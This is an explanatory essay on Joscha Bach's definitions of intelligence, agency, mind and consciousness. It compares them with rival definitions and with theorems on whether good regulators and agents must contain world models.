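# Joscha Bach's definitions of intelligence, agency and modeling

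## What does Bach mean by intelligence and by a model?

Joscha Bach is a German cognitive scientist and AI researcher who studies how a mind could work as a computer program. He defines intelligence as the ability to make models, and his accounts of agency, selfhood and mind all build on that definition. He has set out these ideas mostly in interviews and talks over several years, and his wording varies slightly, so the date of each statement matters.

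Bach studied computer science and philosophy in Berlin. For his doctorate at Osnabrück, he built MicroPsi, a cognitive architecture (a program meant to reproduce the overall organization of a mind) in which motivation and emotion interact with thinking. He then held research posts at the MIT Media Lab, Harvard, the AI Foundation and Intel Labs, and later founded the California Institute for Machine Consciousness. In the Clearer Thinking interview *Is the universe a computer?* (October 2022), he said he entered academia to find out how minds work, and settled on AI because it let him test ideas about the mind by turning them into models that run.

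### What a model is

Bach was already defining a model as "something that explains information" in 2018 (quoted in Danaylov, 2018, *Joscha Bach*). Information here means differences that a system can detect at its boundary with the world, and its meaning is how those differences relate to changes in other information. In 2022, Bach gave the example of a blip on the retina. The blip means something because it predicts other blips, now or a moment later, and would otherwise be noise.

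He defined a model more exactly in 2021, talking with the physicist Anthony Aguirre in the Future of Life Institute's *Joscha Bach and Anthony Aguirre on Digital Physics*. He said a model has "variances", which are parameters that can each vary within a range of admissible values, and "invariances", which are computable relationships that constrain those values with respect to each other. The outside world sets some of the parameters, and the purpose of the model is to make the next values of those parameters predictable.

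Suppose a ball can sit only at the whole-number positions from 0 to 10, and an observer sees it at 2, then 4, then 6. Write x(t) for its position at step t. The observer's model has one thing that varies, x, and one relationship that holds throughout:

x(t+1) = x(t) + 2

The position changes, while the range and step size stay fixed. The observed values are 2, 4 and 6, and the model predicts 8. In *Joscha Bach on AI, Cosmology, Existence and the Bible*, Danaylov (2022) quotes another of Bach's formulations, in which a model combines unchanging regularities with the current state of the world to give the next state. Here the regularity is "add 2" and the state is 6.

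The model fails when the ball keeps moving, because after 10 the rule gives 12, which is outside the range. One fix is to add a second variable, a velocity of +2 or −2, and a rule that the velocity changes sign at either end. The same position can then have two different successors, since a ball at 8 goes to 10 on the way up and to 6 on the way down. The observer sees only positions, but the model includes velocity because it makes the positions predictable.

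The three sightings do not force the answer 8. There are 11¹¹ rules, about 285 billion, that assign a next position to each of the eleven positions. The sightings settle two entries (2 goes to 4, and 4 goes to 6), which leaves 11⁹ rules, about 2.4 billion, divided evenly among the eleven places the ball might go after 6. An observer who expects 8 therefore prefers one short relationship to a long arbitrary table. Bach's 2021 definition does not mention such a preference, but he introduces one elsewhere in the conversation when he says that a mind splits the universe into things according to what is salient and what compresses well. "The ball" is already a product of that splitting. He also holds that we can say whether models of the outside world predict, but he declines to call them true in the way that theorems are true.

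The word "computable" also matters, because a relationship that no machine could evaluate would not help anyone predict an object's next position. Bach distinguishes a value from the procedure for computing it. He argues that no observer will ever hold all the digits of pi, so nothing in the physical world can operate by having them all.

### Making models, as opposed to having them

Bach defines intelligence as the ability to make such models. A system shows this ability when it works out the rule "add 2" from sightings of the ball, then adds velocity to its model when the rule fails at the wall. If someone types that rule into a program, the program predicts the ball's position perfectly up to the wall, but it has not made a model.

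In 2022 he added that intelligence usually serves control, which means bringing something closer to a preferred state. He distinguished intelligence from rationality, since many irrational people are highly intelligent and many rational people are not. He also distinguished it from picking the right goals and from being smart, a word he didn't define in that answer. On this view, a gambler who understands the odds exactly and bets everything anyway does not lack intelligence.

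Bach also separates intelligence from consciousness. In a later interview, which Rutt summarizes in *EP 334 Worldviews*, he treated them as relatively independent dimensions and gave Waymo's driverless car as an example of high intelligence without consciousness. The example is slightly awkward because the same conversation took up AI researcher François Chollet's argument that deploying a skill is not intelligent. If the car only applies what its training produced, then the model-making happened in training. But the car also has to build a new model of each street, including its cyclists and parked vans, and that counts as intelligence under Bach's definition.

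### From patterns to the systems behind them

Spencer Greenberg, the host of Clearer Thinking, asked Bach whether an IQ test measures the ability to make models. Bach thought it partly does. Raven's Progressive Matrices show a grid of symbols with one missing, and the test-taker works out what belongs in the gap. This takes pattern recognition, which Bach considers the core of modeling. He accepts that psychologists have relatively robust measures of a general factor behind scores on different tests, though he notes that IQ remains hotly debated. He objects to the kinds of patterns the tests contain. Many patterns are correlations, like the arrangements of pixels by which a program recognizes a bird. A computation that runs once from input to output can capture such a pattern, even with the added complication that the bird can rotate and move.

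This approach fails for other patterns. For example, a lamp might have a single button that turns it on if it is off and off if it is on. Someone who records only each press and its result will find that half the presses leave the lamp on, so they can't predict the result from the press alone. If they add one hidden variable, the lamp's state before the press, they can predict every outcome. The lamp is a small state machine, which means its behavior depends on an internal state as well as on its input.

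Bach says agents are state machines too, and typically Turing complete, which means they can in principle run any algorithm. A table pairing what a person sees with what they do next will fail for the same reason the lamp's record did, only far worse. To predict the person, the modeler needs a program that goes through something like the person's steps. Greenberg described this as building an algorithm to predict another algorithm, and Bach agreed. Raven's matrices do not require building an algorithm, so Bach suggested a different test, in which children who have never learned to program write programs from scratch. He thinks the results could predict later cognitive performance, but he offered no data for this conjecture.

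He sees the same progression in human development, where infants learn to recognize patterns and people later mostly look for the causal systems that produce them. In 2021 he said that causality does not exist independently of how a mind divides the universe into things, and he told Rutt that it is ultimately a property of models. A causal model of the lamp is a better model than the record of presses because it also covers cases nobody has tried, such as pressing the button twice in quick succession.

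Bach compares whole systems on many dimensions. Cats and humans, for example, are both intelligent, but they differ on more than one scale. He lists perception, reasoning, learning, language, autonomy, control of a body, collaboration with other minds and several more, and he uses the same list to compare machines with animals. This gives a fuller picture than a single number such as storage capacity or processing speed, but it somewhat stretches his definition of intelligence as model-making. Control of a body surely draws on models, yet two systems with equally good models of a staircase may climb it very differently, and autonomy is even harder to describe as a kind of modeling. The list seems best read as a profile of what intelligent systems can do, with model-making as the ability they share.

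### Three rival definitions

In 2007 the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence by results, as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They also gave it a formula. For an agent π,

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments μ. V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes that environment, so simple environments count more than complicated ones.

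Simple cases show the difference from Bach. An astronomer who predicts comets accurately but can't affect them has made excellent models without achieving any goal that involves moving a comet. A creature with the right built-in reflexes does well in its home environment without making any models. The gap narrows as the range of environments widens, because built-in reflexes are no longer enough and an agent that keeps succeeding presumably has to learn which environment it is in. Bach's remark about the service of control also narrows the gap, because it connects modeling to achieving goals.

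Pei Wang, in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, objects to Legg and Hutter on different grounds. They considered it superfluous or wrong to build resource limits into the definition, and AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal agent, assumes infinite computing power. Wang makes these limits central, defining intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. An intelligent system has a roughly constant capacity, can face new tasks at any moment with time pressure on each, and cannot restrict what those tasks will be about. It has no perfect procedure to follow, or lacks the resources to run it. Wang treats a fixed ability, such as instinct in an animal or ordinary computation in a machine, as the opposite of intelligence.

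Wang and Bach probably disagree most deeply about how little intelligence a thing can have. Bach (2020), in *What makes an intelligent system generally intelligent?*, starts by supposing that any system that can make models has some degree of intelligence. On that basis, a routine that fits a line to data points has a little intelligence. Wang would say it has none because it runs a predetermined algorithm, and he thinks a definition that includes ordinary computer programs is too broad for researchers to learn anything new from it. A defender of Bach can reply that a sharp boundary is not very useful if cats, infants and learning programs really do lie on a continuum. But the definition then gives researchers little guidance on what to build next, which is one of the things Wang wants a definition for.

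Chollet's definition of intelligence is the closest to Bach's, by Bach's own account. Bach describes it as the ability to generalize, and says it is closely related to his own but more formal. The full definition measures how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much experience it needed. On this view, intelligence is the ability to design skills, while most human tests mix that ability with skills people already have. The program with "add 2" typed in has a skill, but Chollet would want to know how many examples another system needed to learn it by itself. Bach's definition doesn't take that number into account.

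### Is there such a thing as general intelligence?

If intelligence is making models, general intelligence should be the ability to model anything. In his 2020 talk, Bach questioned whether that ability exists, since many functions cannot be learned, and asked whether humans are generally intelligent.

A function of the kind he had in mind can be built from a hundred yes-or-no inputs by tossing a coin to decide the output for each combination. There are about 10³⁰ combinations. A learner that has seen the outputs for a billion of them still has only even odds of predicting the next one, because the outputs are unrelated to each other. In Bach's terms, the function has plenty of variances but no invariance short of the whole table of outputs, so there is no pattern for any mind or machine to find.

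General intelligence is impossible if "general" has to cover every function. Bach's other remarks suggest a weaker meaning. He says the world is learnable because information carries over from one moment to the next, and we can track how it changes. Coin-toss tables are then a poor guide to the world, and a system could be general with respect to the kinds of order the world contains. Wang avoids the problem differently, by defining adaptation as the attempt to use past experience, which still counts when the future is unlike the past. On his view, a system can be open to every task even if it fails at many.

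A more practical answer is to measure AI against people. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines artificial general intelligence as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and provides a framework for scoring this numerically. The definition settles what to measure, but doesn't answer Bach's question of whether a well-educated adult's intelligence is general.

### The missing measure

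Bach's definition of intelligence as "the ability to make models" doesn't include a way to measure that ability. One system might find the ball's rule after three sightings, another after a million, and a third by listing all 285 billion possible rules and eliminating those that don't fit. All three make the same model, so the definition provides no basis for ranking them, though most people would immediately do so. Wang makes a related objection to AIXI, that people do not usually regard trying every possibility as an intelligent way to solve a problem.

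In 2022, Bach criticized Chollet for not discussing open variables, and asked how a system should allocate its resources and account for those it uses in making decisions. He connected this to the deeper question of an agent's place in the universe, which any sufficiently general agent must eventually face. Although he has considered resource use, he never included it in his definition, and his criticism of Chollet applies more strongly to his own wording. He also mentioned how fast a model converges as one possible metric, but favored his many dimensions instead.

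The objection is sound if the definition is meant to decide which of two systems is more intelligent. It is weaker against the claim about what kind of ability intelligence is. Rival definitions do supply numbers, but they have limits too. No program can compute K in general, so nobody can calculate a Legg–Hutter score exactly. The 2025 framework can be applied, but only by making human adults the standard.

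### GPT-3 and what came after

Bach applied the definition to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. In October 2022 he called such models purely statistical. They learn by filling gaps in text, which picks up correlations but makes causal structure much harder to find. He also said GPT-3 had amnesia, since its working memory lasted only for a single request. Greenberg added that a network with a fixed number of layers can only approximate an algorithm, because it cannot keep running until the algorithm finishes.

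But Bach was not certain of these limits. He suspected that a system trained on text alone could eventually work out physics and perspective, since books describe both, though he thought GPT-3 was still quite far from doing so. He disagreed with the critic Gary Marcus, who considered the limits obvious. Bach expected language models to reach limits earlier than some other approaches, but said he had no proof. He also proposed a thought experiment in which GPT-3 controls a robot. One module turns the robot's sensations into a story, another turns GPT-3's continuation of the story into movements, and GPT-3 learns from what happens. Bach asked in what way this would not be an intelligent system.

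People have since built systems much like that, usually without the robot. Newer models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which weakens Greenberg's point about layers. They also act in software environments and receive the results. In the debate at Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, one critic suggested that people ask for a body because general intelligence requires receiving feedback from an environment and responding to it adaptively. A software environment can provide that feedback.

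ARC-AGI-3, the latest in a series of tests that Chollet started, comes close to measuring intelligence as Bach defines it. It puts the player into small game-like environments without stating the rules, so the player has to act, watch what changes and infer how each environment works.

If a language model does well on such a test, it is hard to maintain that it only picks up correlations in text. But a score is evidence about behavior, and cannot by itself show what variables and relationships the network represents internally. The software around the model may also account for part of the score. The language model in Bach's robot was likewise one part among several, and his question was about the whole machine.

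## When does a system that controls something become an agent?

A thermostat keeps a room near a chosen temperature, which makes it a controller in Bach's sense but not yet an agent. He described how controllers work in *Nature of Reality, Dreams, and Consciousness*, a 2021 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast. A controller regulates some value and has a set point, which is the level that value should be at. A sensor measures how far the value is from the set point, and an effector (here the heater) acts to reduce the difference. The environment keeps disturbing the value, so the controller has to keep correcting it.

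If a thermostat's set point is 20 degrees and the room is at 17, the sensor registers a deviation of 3 degrees and the heater comes on. If someone then opens a window, the room cools and the cycle repeats. Nothing in this loop represents the temperature an hour from now.

In his 2022 Clearer Thinking interview, Bach said that a controller becomes an agent when it can model the future. It can then work out that its actions cause the future to branch, and that some branches are preferable to others.

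In an invented example, a heater has a strong setting and a gentle one, and whichever it starts with stays on for three hours. The strong setting gets the temperature right in the first hour and then overshoots, so the errors are 0, 3 and 3 degrees. The gentle setting leaves the room 1 degree too cold for all three hours. A controller that minimizes the present error picks the strong setting, for a total error of 6. A system that minimizes the total error it predicts over the three hours picks the gentle setting, for a total of 3, and is an agent in Bach's sense.

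Adding up the errors is only one way to rank the branches. Suppose the system gives later hours less weight, multiplying the second hour's error by w and the third hour's by w². The total is then 3w + 3w² for the strong setting and 1 + w + w² for the gentle one, so the strong setting has the lower total whenever w is below about 0.37. A system with a weight of 0.3 would predict the overshoot and choose the strong setting anyway. It would still be an agent, although its choice would look the same as the simple controller's. Conversely, a manufacturer could wire the heater to use the gentle setting every time, which would achieve the total of 3 without predicting anything.

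A single choice therefore can't reveal whether a system is an agent. *Agency from a causal perspective* uses a more informative test: whether a system would change its behavior to still reach its goal if its circumstances changed. Suppose the heater's controller learns that a window will be open from the second hour on, which would cancel the overshoot. A system that predicts will switch to the strong setting at once. One that learns only from results will need a few cold evenings first, and the hard-wired heater will never switch. The article treats adaptation as a matter of degree, whereas Bach counts a system as an agent only once it compares actions in a model before taking them.

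In 2021 he had defined an agent as "a controller with a set point generator". This definition and the 2022 one often classify systems the same way. The predicting heater fits both, because it in effect sets its own target for the first hour, one degree too cold, based on what it predicts for later. But a timer that lowers the set point every night also generates set points, and it has no model of the future. The 2022 definition is more useful because it excludes the timer.

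### Goals and attractors

In an essay for a 2017 contest run by the Foundational Questions Institute (FQXi), Bach had already asked how a physical system can have goals. Aguirre and Foster collected the prize-winning entries in *Wandering Towards a Goal*. In his abstract, Bach distinguished goals from attractor states, which a system's dynamics carry it toward from many starting points. He wrote that goals belong to systems that are at least minimally intentional, and he looked for the simplest description under which a system represents, chooses, commits to and pursues a goal.

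A marble in a bowl ends up at the bottom wherever it starts, but it does none of those four things. Goals can also exist without an attractor. A mathematician may spend years trying to prove a false statement, although no course of events leads to a proof. These cases support Bach's distinction, but one reader complained in the contest's discussion thread that the essay never discusses attractors, although its abstract promised to.

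Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, defends the opposite view. He interprets a goal as a far-from-equilibrium attractor, one that lasts only while energy flows through the system, which rules out the marble. He argues that this definition also explains the usual signs of goal-directedness, such as reaching the same end from different starting points and persisting after a disturbance. By this definition, a room with a working thermostat seems to have a goal, and so do many other systems that Bach would call mere controllers. The mathematician's unreachable goal is harder to explain this way.

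Another participant in the thread credited Bach's essay with identifying four functions that goals require: encoding, prediction, preference and decision. In the heater example, encoding would turn sensor signals into a description of the room. Prediction would take that description and a possible setting and return a forecast such as 0, 3, 3. Preference would rank the forecasts, and decision would use the ranking to choose a setting. An ordinary thermostat has simple versions of encoding, preference and decision, but no prediction.

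The same participant asked why these functions develop so often in nature. Bach replied that evolution makes them possible and that they develop because they are useful. He claimed that if a system has enough resources for general computation and develops a model that allows goal-directed action, it will on average outperform all similar systems. The condition about resources matters because a bacterium that lives for an hour in a uniform broth may do better with a reflex that uses few resources.

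In *A Tale of Two Animats*, another entry in the contest, Albantakis (2017) compared two types of simulated organisms whose small neural networks had evolved in the same simple environment. In one type, the connections run only forward. She too ties having goals to a system's internal causal structure, so for her, as for Bach, competent behavior is not enough.

### Does control require a model?

If every successful controller had to contain a model, Bach's line between controllers and agents would be hard to maintain. The best-known argument that it must is the good regulator theorem, which a commenter said Bach's essay discussed. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, consider a regulator whose response r combines with the system's state s to produce an outcome z. They call a regulator optimal when the outcomes have the lowest possible entropy, a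 measure of how widely they are spread. They prove that the simplest optimal regulator follows a mapping

r = h(s)

so that each state of the system has one fixed response.

To prove this, suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes produces outcome A and sometimes outcome B. If in that state it always produced whichever of the two is more common overall, the outcomes would be less spread out, so the regulator was not optimal. An optimal regulator may still alternate between responses that lead to the same outcome, but the simplest optimal regulator will not, because alternating adds needless complexity.

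Conant and Ashby concluded that a brain must form models of its environment to regulate successfully and efficiently. But the mapping h is a very weak kind of model. John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, pointed out that a regulator that just copies the system's state would count as a model, and that the proof assumes the regulator already has perfect information about that state. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, add that h can be constant. A radiator stuck on medium satisfies the theorem if it keeps a thick-walled room at 20 degrees in any weather, even though it doesn't respond to the weather. A radiator that always brings the room to 40 degrees would also satisfy it, because entropy measures only how much the temperature varies.

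Before the proof, Conant and Ashby make a distinction that is more useful for understanding Bach. When a cow's blood cools, its brain responds to this error by triggering extra heat production. In an icy wind, the cow starts producing extra heat before its blood cools, because its skin senses the cause of the coming error. This kind of regulation can in principle be perfect, whereas a system that responds only to errors must let some happen. The cow's reflex falls between the thermostat and Bach's agent, because it anticipates an error but needs only a link from cold skin to heat production, with no comparison of alternatives.

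Wentworth repaired the theorem by adding conditions under which a regulator must store a real model. For example, a navigator takes star readings in the evening and has to record them in the shortest possible note. At midnight the navigator is told which port to sail to and must choose the best course using only the note and that order. If the order could name any port, the note has to preserve everything the readings reveal about the ship's position. Wentworth proved that under such conditions the stored information is equivalent to the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that a perfect reasoner would assign to each possible state after seeing the data. The regulator must make optimal decisions, receive information in stages and store as little as possible. The possible later information must also be varied enough that any difference in the posterior could affect the best decision.

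This supports Bach's view that models serve control, but only for regulators that meet these demanding conditions. It concerns what the regulator stores, and doesn't show that the regulator compares possible futures one by one.

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a much broader result by changing what counts as having a model. An observer chooses a set of good states for the agent and environment together. The agent is a good regulator if the pair can start in that set and stay in it indefinitely. The paper proves that an observer can then interpret each of the agent's internal states as a belief about the environment, and that these beliefs update consistently as the agent acts and receives sensor readings.

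For example, a room might warm by one degree per step when its heater is on and cool by one degree when it is off. The heater switches on at 19 degrees and off at 20. The combinations "on at 19" and "off at 20" then alternate forever, and an observer can interpret "on" as the belief that the room is at 19. An ordinary thermostat therefore has beliefs under this theorem. So does a doorstop, although its belief never changes because it has only one internal state. Virgo and colleagues call such models trivial, and contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose internal states change with each clue. They stress that the interpretation belongs to the observer as much as to the system. The theorem applies to both agents and controllers, so it can't distinguish them.

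Richens and colleagues provide the best support for Bach. They set out to test an idea from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who proposed in 1991 that intelligent behavior needs no internal representation because the world is its own best model. Their environment has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and its rules never change. The agent sees the full state and does not act randomly. It receives goals with up to n steps, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Anyone who can observe its choices under different goals can then estimate the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

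√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.24 for 11-step goals and 0.07 for 101-step goals. Agents that succeed at longer goals must therefore contain more accurate information about the world.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose only the agent knows how likely a lever is to work. With its first move, the agent commits to aiming for either at most r successes in ten pulls or more than r. If an ideal agent aims for "more than 6" when r is 6, but for "at most 7" when r is 7, the lever probably works about 70% of the time. Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered model still had a low average error.

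The opposite is true of short-sighted agents. If an agent only has to reach its goal on the very next step, it can act optimally even though its choices give no information about the probabilities. It needs to know which action is best, but not how likely that action is to work. This closely matches Bach's distinction, since the heater that minimizes present error needs no model, while reaching goals many steps away requires one. The match isn't complete, because Bach's definition includes comparing futures, and the theorem shows only that the agent's policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan.

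*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and can't see the full state. The extension requires δ to be below one half, because an agent that chooses between two bets by tossing a coin can do half as well as the best agent without revealing anything. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the real states of the world and the agent can reach one without noticing. Cifuentes points out that if goals referred to observations instead, an optimal agent might not need to know the underlying world. A penalty for slowness might also break the theorem, because the theorem's goals have no deadline and moving at random is an optimal way to pursue them. Most practical goals have deadlines, so it is unclear how far the extension applies to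 them.

### A goal supplied in a prompt

In Bach's thought experiment, GPT-3 controls a robot by continuing a story about it. He suggested that GPT-3 could also be told what the robot wants. GPT-3 would then have to work out how the robot tries to get it, and how this changes what the robot wants.

Most parts of the definition are easy to find in this machine. The goal is a sentence in the story, and the robot's sensations, translated into text, show how far away the goal is. A continuation such as "the robot closed the window and the room warmed up" also contains a prediction, but of only one possible future. To be an agent in Bach's sense, the system would have to consider several continuations and choose among them, whether in text or inside the network. Bach came close to this when he suggested that GPT-3 could generate many plausible solutions and the robot could try them as experiments.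 But trying a solution in the world is different from comparing it with others in a model, and it can damage the robot.

Today's AI agents can compare plans in writing. A coding agent told to make a program pass its tests can draft two repair plans, consider what each would break, and carry out one of them. It may remove a faulty module, which raises the number of failing tests from 3 to 40, and then write a replacement that brings the number to 0. A controller that minimized present failures would never take the first step. This behavior is good evidence of agency in Bach's sense, but not conclusive, because the written plan may not have produced the action, or the agent may have learned the whole sequence as a habit. Habit becomes a less plausible explanation as tasks become longer and less familiar. Such tasks would also require a more accurate model under the theorem by Richens and colleagues,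 if its assumptions held for software.

Such a model could be quite narrow. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents (2026)* notes that people use the term "world model" for everything from learned simulators to video generators, and that a model has to capture only the properties that matter for its purpose. A coding agent, for example, needs to predict the effects of its edits, but not the weather.

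A goal supplied in a prompt meets Bach's 2022 criterion, which requires a preference about the future but doesn't restrict where the preference comes from. A thermostat's set point is also chosen by its owner. Richens and colleagues likewise study agents that receive their goals from outside, and they include instruction-following among the behaviors they cover. Bach's 2021 definition is less clear, because it requires the agent to generate set points. A coding agent generates many intermediate goals, such as "find the function that fails", but the user supplies the goal they serve. It is an agent by that definition if intermediate goals are enough.

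### Intentional action and collective agents

On the standard philosophical view, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, an agent is a being that can act intentionally. The standard theory adds that an action is intentional when the right mental states, such as desires, beliefs and intentions, cause it in the right way. Bach's definition has rough counterparts for all three. A preference resembles a desire, a model resembles a set of beliefs, and choosing a branch resembles forming an intention.

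The phrase "in the right way" points to a problem that Bach's definition doesn't address. Suppose a climber is holding another man on a rope and intends to loosen his grip to escape the weight and danger. The intention unnerves him so much that his hands slip, so he doesn't let go intentionally, even though he intended to. Bach's definition correctly classifies the climber as an agent, but it provides no test for which of his movements are actions. A theory of what makes a system an agent may not need such a test, but a theory of responsibility does.

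A dispute about which systems have mental states also complicates the standard theory. The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that attributing beliefs and desires to a system is appropriate when it helps to predict the system's behavior. His view, which Virgo and colleagues build on, makes it easy to accept AI systems as agents. Realists require a system to have the right internal states. Bach seems closer to the realists, since his agent must contain the model it uses to compare futures.

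In 2009, Barandiaran and colleagues proposed a third approach, which gives nearly the opposite results to Bach's. Their minimal agent needs no mental representation, but it must regulate its exchanges with its environment and maintain itself through metabolism. Bacteria qualify, but existing AI systems do not. By Bach's definition, a bacterium that only reacts to its surroundings is a controller, while a coding agent that compares plans is an agent. Bach's definition is more useful for predicting what a system will do when circumstances change, and the metabolic one for asking whether anything is at stake for the system itself.

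Bach also applies his definition to groups. His essay claims that an organization of agents can often meet all the criteria of agency by itself. When a commenter in the FQXi discussion quoted this claim and asked whether a constitutional nation state might be an example, Bach replied that "nation states are certainly agents". He described laws as part of a "normative software" that animates a golem made of individuals, much as individuals are made of cells.

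A group can plausibly be an agent because its members can divide the four functions among themselves. A statistics office encodes the state of the economy, forecasters predict the effects of rival budgets, and a parliament ranks the budgets and adopts one. No single official needs to hold the whole model or make the whole choice. Philosophers still disagree about whether collective agency is anything more than the agency of the group's members.

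"Certainly" is too strong, though, because a group can lack a consistent preference even when each member has one. Suppose three equal parties rank budgets A, B and C. One prefers A to B to C, another B to C to A, and the third C to A to B. Majorities then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so the parliament can forecast every branch and still have no favorite. In a series of pairwise votes, the order of voting decides which budget wins. If the constitution sets that order, the state's preference comes partly from its laws, as Bach's image of software suggests.

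## What does it mean for a mind to model itself?

In his 2021 conversation for the Future of Life Institute, Bach defined a mind as a system that predicts information using a global model. The word "global" distinguishes a mind from a set of predictors that each handle one stream of input. Suppose a barking dog walks behind a sofa while a robot records it with a camera and a microphone. A program that predicts images only from earlier images loses track of the dog. A global model represents one dog as the cause of both the images and the barks, so it can use the barks to help predict where the dog will come out. Bach did not require a mind to have first-person consciousness.

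### How the modeler enters the model

Bach thinks the hard part is building a model of the world that keeps up with the senses. Once a system has such a model and faces a hard enough problem, he said, it will also model its own nature and its relationship to the universe.

The robot's camera shows how this might start. A lamp stands at 30 degrees in the room and the camera points at angle c, so the lamp appears in the image at

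p = 30 − c

When the camera turns from 0 to 10 degrees, the lamp shifts from 30 to 20, and everything else in view shifts by the same amount. Without c, the model would have to include some other reason for all the furniture moving at once. Adding c accounts for the shift with a single number that describes the robot rather than the room.

A single number is hardly a self, but the robot needs a fuller model of itself to predict what its camera will show in ten minutes. It has to predict where it will have gone, which depends on what it can do and what it prefers, so its model has to include an agent with its own abilities and preferences. A robot that only reacts to the current image doesn't need this. Bach may have had this difference in mind when he referred to a hard enough problem, though he gave no threshold.

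The self-model has to omit most of the robot, because an uncompressed copy of the whole model would leave no space to model the dog. *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis* (Fitz, 2025), a paper from Bach's institute, describes the self as a simplified control interface and a "useful fiction".

Bach draws a stronger conclusion, that the "I" is a representation of the agent and not the agent itself. Fitz gives the example of a meditator who resolves to attend to their breath for an hour and within minutes is thinking about work. They didn't decide to stop attending, or to notice that they had stopped. These events are easier to explain if the "I" is a partial account of an organism whose control is spread over many processes than if it is the whole agent.

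The self can still affect what a person does. Bach holds that the brain acts on its story about the person, so someone whose story includes being bad at mathematics may drop a mathematics course. He told Rutt that being real means being implemented as a causal pattern that drives behavior, and that the self meets this standard to some degree.

### Sentience and consciousness

In the 2022 Clearer Thinking interview, Bach said a system becomes sentient when it discovers itself in relation to its environment, and that this is not the same as consciousness. Many writers instead use "sentience" for the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. In 2021 Bach had applied the word to whole civilizations, and counted physics and the study of the mind as part of humanity's attempt to become sentient.

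A self-model can be badly wrong, but sentience requires it to be at least partly right. Bach has aphantasia, so he has no conscious access to mental images while awake. He told Rutt that most people he had talked to with this condition discovered it very late, because it had never occurred to them that other people's perception might differ. When a meditation teacher asked them to visualize something, they took it as a metaphor. Their detailed self-models contained a mistake about how their own minds worked. Correcting it made them slightly more sentient in Bach's sense, but not more conscious.

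Bach has recently used "consciousness" to mean the perception that perceiving is going on. He suspects it is almost binary, with a brief unstable phase on waking or under anesthesia. He told Rutt that people differ in what they are conscious of and in how well they find patterns, but conjectured that the ability to experience the act of experiencing is the same in everyone. If he is right, a mind could become more intelligent without becoming more conscious.

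### Agents inside agents

In 2021 Bach described an attention agent inside a learning agent, which is itself inside a control agent. The control agent directs the organism's relationship to the world. The learning agent changes the organism's models, and the attention agent decides what to learn from, which part of a model to change, and when to undo a change.

When a cook's soup is too salty, the control agent supplies the reason to care, the desire for a good dinner. The learning agent can revise the recipe. The attention agent singles out the stock cubes as the likely cause, and drops that idea if the next soup is still too salty. Without the attention agent, the cook might also change the carrots, the pot and the cooking time, and would need many more dinners to find the mistake.

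Bach bases his argument for an attention agent on this kind of efficiency. Machine learning relies heavily on backpropagation, which works out how much each connection in a network contributed to an error and adjusts them all. The brain is less neatly layered and learns from far fewer examples, so he infers that it must select what to change. He saw transformers, the networks behind today's language models, as a step in this direction because they use a mechanism called attention. The resemblance is loose, because a transformer's attention selects which parts of the input to combine, while ordinary training still adjusts connections throughout the network.

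The nesting also limits what a person can control. Bach said people don't directly control their own motivation, but the models they form while paying attention influence what the whole agent does.

### From attention to coherence

In 2021, Bach defined consciousness as "the control model of our attention". He said attention holds some features stable, treating them as what is currently the case, so that others can vary. Another representation records how the mind is attending to something, for example as a sensation or a memory. The attention process also keeps checking that it is still the one paying attention. When this check stops, people drift off and often fall asleep.

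Bach's later account is the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis, the idea that a computer could be conscious if it had the right functional organization. He presented it in an essay with Hikari Sorensen and in a talk that the Lifeboat Foundation posted as *Joscha Bach delivers “The Machine Consciousness Hypothesis” at Future Day 2026*. The *Foundational White Paper* of CIMC, the institute Bach founded, describes the required organization as a pattern involving second-order perception, the maximization of coherence, and self-organizing development.

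Second-order perception is the perception of perception. Bach told Rutt that it happens immediately, without inference. He compared its function to a blockchain's consensus algorithm, where many computers have to agree that each token is in exactly one wallet. Brain regions model different parts of the world, and their models likewise have to fit together.

Suppose someone wakes in a dim room and sees a tall shape by the door. The outline suggests a person, but the shape doesn't move, and the sleeper remembers hanging a coat there. "Intruder" conflicts with two of these clues and "coat" with only one, since coats rarely have that outline. The sleeper attends to the conflict, and a second look resolves it by revealing a hat above the coat. Safron, Klimaj and Sheikhbahaee similarly describe the process in *Integrated World Modeling Theory (IWMT) and the Human Consciousness Hypothesis (HCH)*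 as reducing violated constraints by directing attention to inconsistencies. Attention therefore remains part of the later theory, which also explains its purpose.

The proposed order of development has changed more. In 2021 Bach put perception first and treated consciousness as comparatively simple. Under the institute's Genesis principle, consciousness is an early learning algorithm that complex intelligence depends on. By this account, an infant is conscious before it has a good model of the world, and consciousness helps build that model.

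Increasing coherence isn't enough to make a system conscious, because a database that checks its own records and repairs contradictions does that too. Bach would presumably answer that the database doesn't perceive its own perceiving. That answer depends largely on what counts as perception, which is hard to decide for a program that monitors its own sensor readings.

### Does consciousness need a self?

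In Fitz's summary of the hypothesis, the mind is the substrate of representations, the self is a model of an agent within it, and consciousness is the awareness that perception is occurring. Bach told Rutt that second-order perception is "not yet selfhood", and that the first-person perspective can be absent in dreams, deep meditation and states of flow. So under the hypothesis, consciousness doesn't require a self in the sense of a person with a point of view and a history.

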